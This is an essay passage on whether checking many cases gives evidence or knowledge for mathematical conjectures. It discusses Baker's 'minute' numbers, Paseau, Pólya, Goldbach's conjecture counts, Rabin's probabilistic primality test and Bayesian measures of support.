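Gottlob Frege argued in 1884 that arithmetic is poorly suited to generalising from cases. When we generalise about physical things, we assume that one place or time is as good as another, other things being equal. But he wrote that a number's position in the series is "not a matter of indifference". For example, four is a square, but nothing about four gives us reason to expect five to be one.

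We can generalize from checked cases even when the cases vary, as animals and chemicals do, if we check a varied selection. Baker (2007), in *Is There A Problem Of Induction For Mathematics?*, argued that we can't do this in arithmetic because we can only check small numbers. He called a number *minute* if we could write it in ordinary decimal notation, using exponents but not exponents of exponents. Every number we check is minute, infinitely many numbers are not, and a number's size is known to affect its properties. He concluded that checked cases alone should not raise our confidence at all in a claim about all numbers.

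Some philosophers replied that scientific evidence also comes only from a small region, the part of the universe near us. Baker answers that nearness is a fact about our position, which we have no reason to think affects how things behave, whereas smallness is a property of the numbers themselves, and we know that it matters.

A more damaging reply concerns Baker's one possible example of a claim that holds for all minute numbers and then fails. He used the claim about li(x), because one old upper limit for its first failure was too large to write in the permitted notation. But in 2010 Yannick Saouter and Patrick Demichel proved that the first failure occurs no later than a little over 10³¹⁶, which is a minute number.

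In his 2024 paper, Baker still holds that the first thousand numbers are a biased sample, but he now thinks the bias makes them better evidence. A thousand athletes are a biased sample of humanity, but they are a more demanding test of a supposed limit on human strength than a thousand people picked at random. He argues that small numbers are demanding in a similar way because they include the first examples of most important properties and many numbers with unusual combinations of properties, such as 144, the only number above 1 that is both a square and a Fibonacci number. Claims often fail at such numbers. For example, Goldbach's conjecture has to exclude 2, and Pólya's has to exclude 1, which has no prime factors.

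This seems right for claims that fail because of a special property of a number. It doesn't help with the claims about li(x), Pólya's count or Mertens's total, which fail when many waves line up. That is no more likely at a number that is prime, square or the first of its kind, so the first thousand numbers were an easy test. Baker allows for exceptions when larger numbers are more likely to give counterexamples. For instance, no number below 87,539,319 is a sum of two positive cubes in three different ways. But to recognise an exception, we need to know something about the claim beyond the list of cases.

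Paseau (2023), in *Non-deductive justification in mathematics*, argues against the idea that larger cases are always better evidence. Suppose we measure support on a scale from 0 to 1, and each newly checked case adds some. The total can't pass 1, so the additions must eventually become tiny, and some initial run of cases provides nearly all the support that checking could ever give. The argument is sound, but it doesn't limit how long that run is, and it would work equally well if we checked the numbers in another order. It therefore gives no reason to think the first thousand cases, or the first 10¹⁸, are enough.

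### Why mathematicians check cases

Pólya thought that checked cases could be good evidence. In *Mathematics and Plausible Reasoning* (1954), he wrote that verifying a theorem in particular cases gave him the confidence to begin a difficult proof, and he endorsed the traditional professor's advice: "When you have satisfied yourself that the theorem is true, you start proving it." He did not regard checking cases as a substitute for proof, and Rips and Asmuth, in *Mathematical Induction and Induction in Mathematics*, quote his view that the two kinds of reasoning "complete each other".

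James Franklin similarly argued in 1987 that anyone can produce conjectures, but a mathematician has to decide which ones deserve months of work. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* explains, a defender of proof can reply that this decision belongs to discovery rather than justification. On this view, checking cases may suggest which conjecture to work on without giving any reason to believe it.

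It is hard to separate a reason to try to prove a conjecture from a reason to believe it. Suppose a mathematician has checked one conjecture for the first thousand numbers and another for only the first five, and the two are otherwise equally attractive. Baker now argues that it would be sensible for the mathematician to try to prove the first. But if the extra 995 cases didn't make that conjecture more likely to be true, it is unclear why the mathematician should prefer it.

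### The evidence for Goldbach's conjecture

Tomás Oliveira e Silva and others have checked by computer that every even number from 4 to about 4 × 10¹⁸ is the sum of two primes. This run is much longer than Pólya's but much shorter than the one for li(x), so judging by its length alone, a larger even number could easily break it.

The number of *ways* to write an even number as a sum of two primes is better evidence. For example, 10 can be written in two ways, as 3 + 7 or 5 + 5.

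| Even number | Ways of writing it as a sum of two primes |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 28 |
| 10,000 | 127 |
| 100,000 | 810 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,402 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 2,274,205 |

The number of ways to write an even number as the sum of two primes goes up and down from one even number to the next, but the trend is upwards. Paseau reports that computers have found at least 500 ways for every even number they have checked from 100,000 onwards. A counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would need the number to drop to 0.

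A rough calculation predicts the growth. There are about N/ln N primes up to N, so there are about ½(N/ln N)² pairs of them. Nearly all of these pairs have an even sum, and the sums are at most 2N. Sharing the pairs among the N even numbers up to 2N gives an average of

N/(2(ln N)²)

ways each. For even numbers up to 4 × 10¹⁸, this comes to about 560 trillion.

But li(x) − π(x) also grew, from 130 to more than 17 billion in the table above, and the claim that it is always positive was false. The two cases differ in how the growing quantity compares with its fluctuations. For li(x), the waves grow as fast as the average gap, so a failure always requires a drop of just under five standard deviations, however large x is. If primes combine roughly at random, an even number that we expect to be a sum of two primes in m ways will usually have an actual count within a few multiples of √m of m. A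 drop to 0 is about 22 standard deviations when m is 500, and about 24 million when m is 560 trillion. Some differences don't shrink relative to the average, such as multiples of 3 having about twice as many ways as other even numbers, but on the standard estimate they never reduce the count below a fixed fraction of the average.

So the small cases of Goldbach's conjecture are the most likely to fail, and computers have already checked them. But we have only observed among small numbers that larger even numbers tend to be the sum of two primes in more ways, so extending this pattern is again reasoning from cases. Paseau accepts that this makes the argument partly circular, but thinks the circularity is harmless unless one already rejects all such reasoning. A stronger answer is that the estimate of the average number of ways comes from the prime number theorem, which mathematicians have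 proved for arbitrarily large numbers. The assumption about random fluctuations has no such proof. Random models of the primes have been wrong before, but by modest amounts, whereas a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture would require an enormous error.

Baker noted in 2007 that this evidence goes beyond a run of true cases, and he didn't dispute its strength. Mathematicians' confidence in the conjecture therefore doesn't show whether the run alone is any evidence for it.

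### Whether strong evidence can give knowledge

One could accept all this and still deny that anyone *knows* Goldbach's conjecture to be true. Since the 1990s Don Fallis has argued that evidence short of proof can give mathematical knowledge. His main example is methods that rely on chance. One is Michael Rabin's 1976 test for primes, which picks random numbers below N and does a short calculation with each. If N is composite, at least three quarters of the possible choices reveal this. Rabin tried 100 choices on 2⁴⁰⁰ − 593, and none showed it to be composite. A composite number would pass all 100 with probability at most (1/4)¹⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Other mathematicians later proved the number prime.

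The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Fallis's finding that mathematicians sometimes accept proofs containing steps that nobody has checked in detail. They trust these proofs partly because they judge that the missing steps could be filled in. The gap in certainty between a proof and a test like Rabin's is therefore smaller than it seems. However, a reader who doubts a missing step can try to fill it in, whereas no amount of extra work turns Rabin's test into a proof.

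Paseau goes through the leading philosophical definitions of knowledge to argue that we can know mathematical statements without proof. Some apply only to facts about the physical world. The others require, for example, that a true belief be justified or come from a reliable process, and good evidence short of proof can meet these conditions. He finds no widely supported definition under which proofs can give mathematical knowledge but other evidence cannot.

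Lotteries raise a difficulty for this view. Someone with one ticket among ten million can be almost certain that it will lose, yet many philosophers deny that she knows this before the draw. Paseau replies that her evidence would be the same if her ticket were going to win, whereas the best mathematical evidence would be different if the claim were false. That is a good reply for Rabin's test, which would almost certainly have exposed a composite number. It is less convincing for a run of small cases, because the claim about li(x) is false even though it holds in every case below 10¹⁹. For Goldbach's conjecture, the reply depends on the argument that a counterexample would probably be small.

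### What makes a conjecture well supported

Pólya's account of plausible reasoning helps to explain why some evidence counts for more. If a conjecture A implies a statement B, and we then learn that B is true, Bayes' theorem gives

Pr(A given B) = Pr(A)/Pr(B).

Suppose A starts at 20 per cent. Learning that B is true raises A only to about 22 per cent if B already had a probability of 90 per cent, but to 80 per cent if B had a probability of 25 per cent. Corfield (2001), in *Bayesianism in Mathematics*, examines this kind of reading of Pólya and concedes the usual difficulty that everything depends on the starting probabilities. Still, the formula shows why another billion cases may add almost nothing. If we would have expected them to hold even if the conjecture were false, Pr(B) is close to 1.

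The same applies to weaker theorems. Goldbach's conjecture implies that every odd number from 7 onwards is a sum of three primes, since subtracting 3 leaves an even number that is a sum of two primes. Harald Helfgott proved this weaker claim in 2013. His proof supports the conjecture only modestly, because mathematicians were already almost sure that the weaker claim was true.

A conjecture is better supported when the margin by which it holds grows faster than the fluctuations that could make it fail. Adrien-Marie Legendre conjectured that there is always a prime between N² and (N + 1)². The expected number of primes there is about N/ln N, which is roughly 13 for N = 50 and 72,000 for N = 1,000,000, so a counterexample is most likely among the early cases, as with Goldbach's conjecture. There is no comparable margin for the conjecture that every perfect number is even. A perfect number equals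 the sum of its smaller divisors, as in 6 = 1 + 2 + 3. Pascal Ochem and Michaël Rao showed in 2012 that an odd one would have to exceed 10¹⁵⁰⁰, but only three perfect numbers lie below 1,000, so checking the first thousand numbers hardly tests the conjecture.

It also helps to know why the cases hold. Asvin G. gives the example, in *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts*, of trying to cover a chessboard with dominoes after two opposite corners have been removed. Each failed attempt gives almost no evidence about whether another arrangement would work. But every domino covers one square of each colour, and the board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can cover it. For the Borwein integrals, the corresponding explanation shows that the pattern must stop.

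Finally, a conjecture may have consequences that are hard to believe. Mathematicians knew before 1958 that Pólya's conjecture implies equations with whole-number coefficients relating the heights of the zeta function's zeros, and they had no reason to expect such equations. A claim can't be more probable than something it is known to imply. A mathematician who gave the equations a 1 per cent chance therefore had to give the conjecture at most 1 per cent, unless she raised her estimate for the equations because of Pólya's 1,500 cases.
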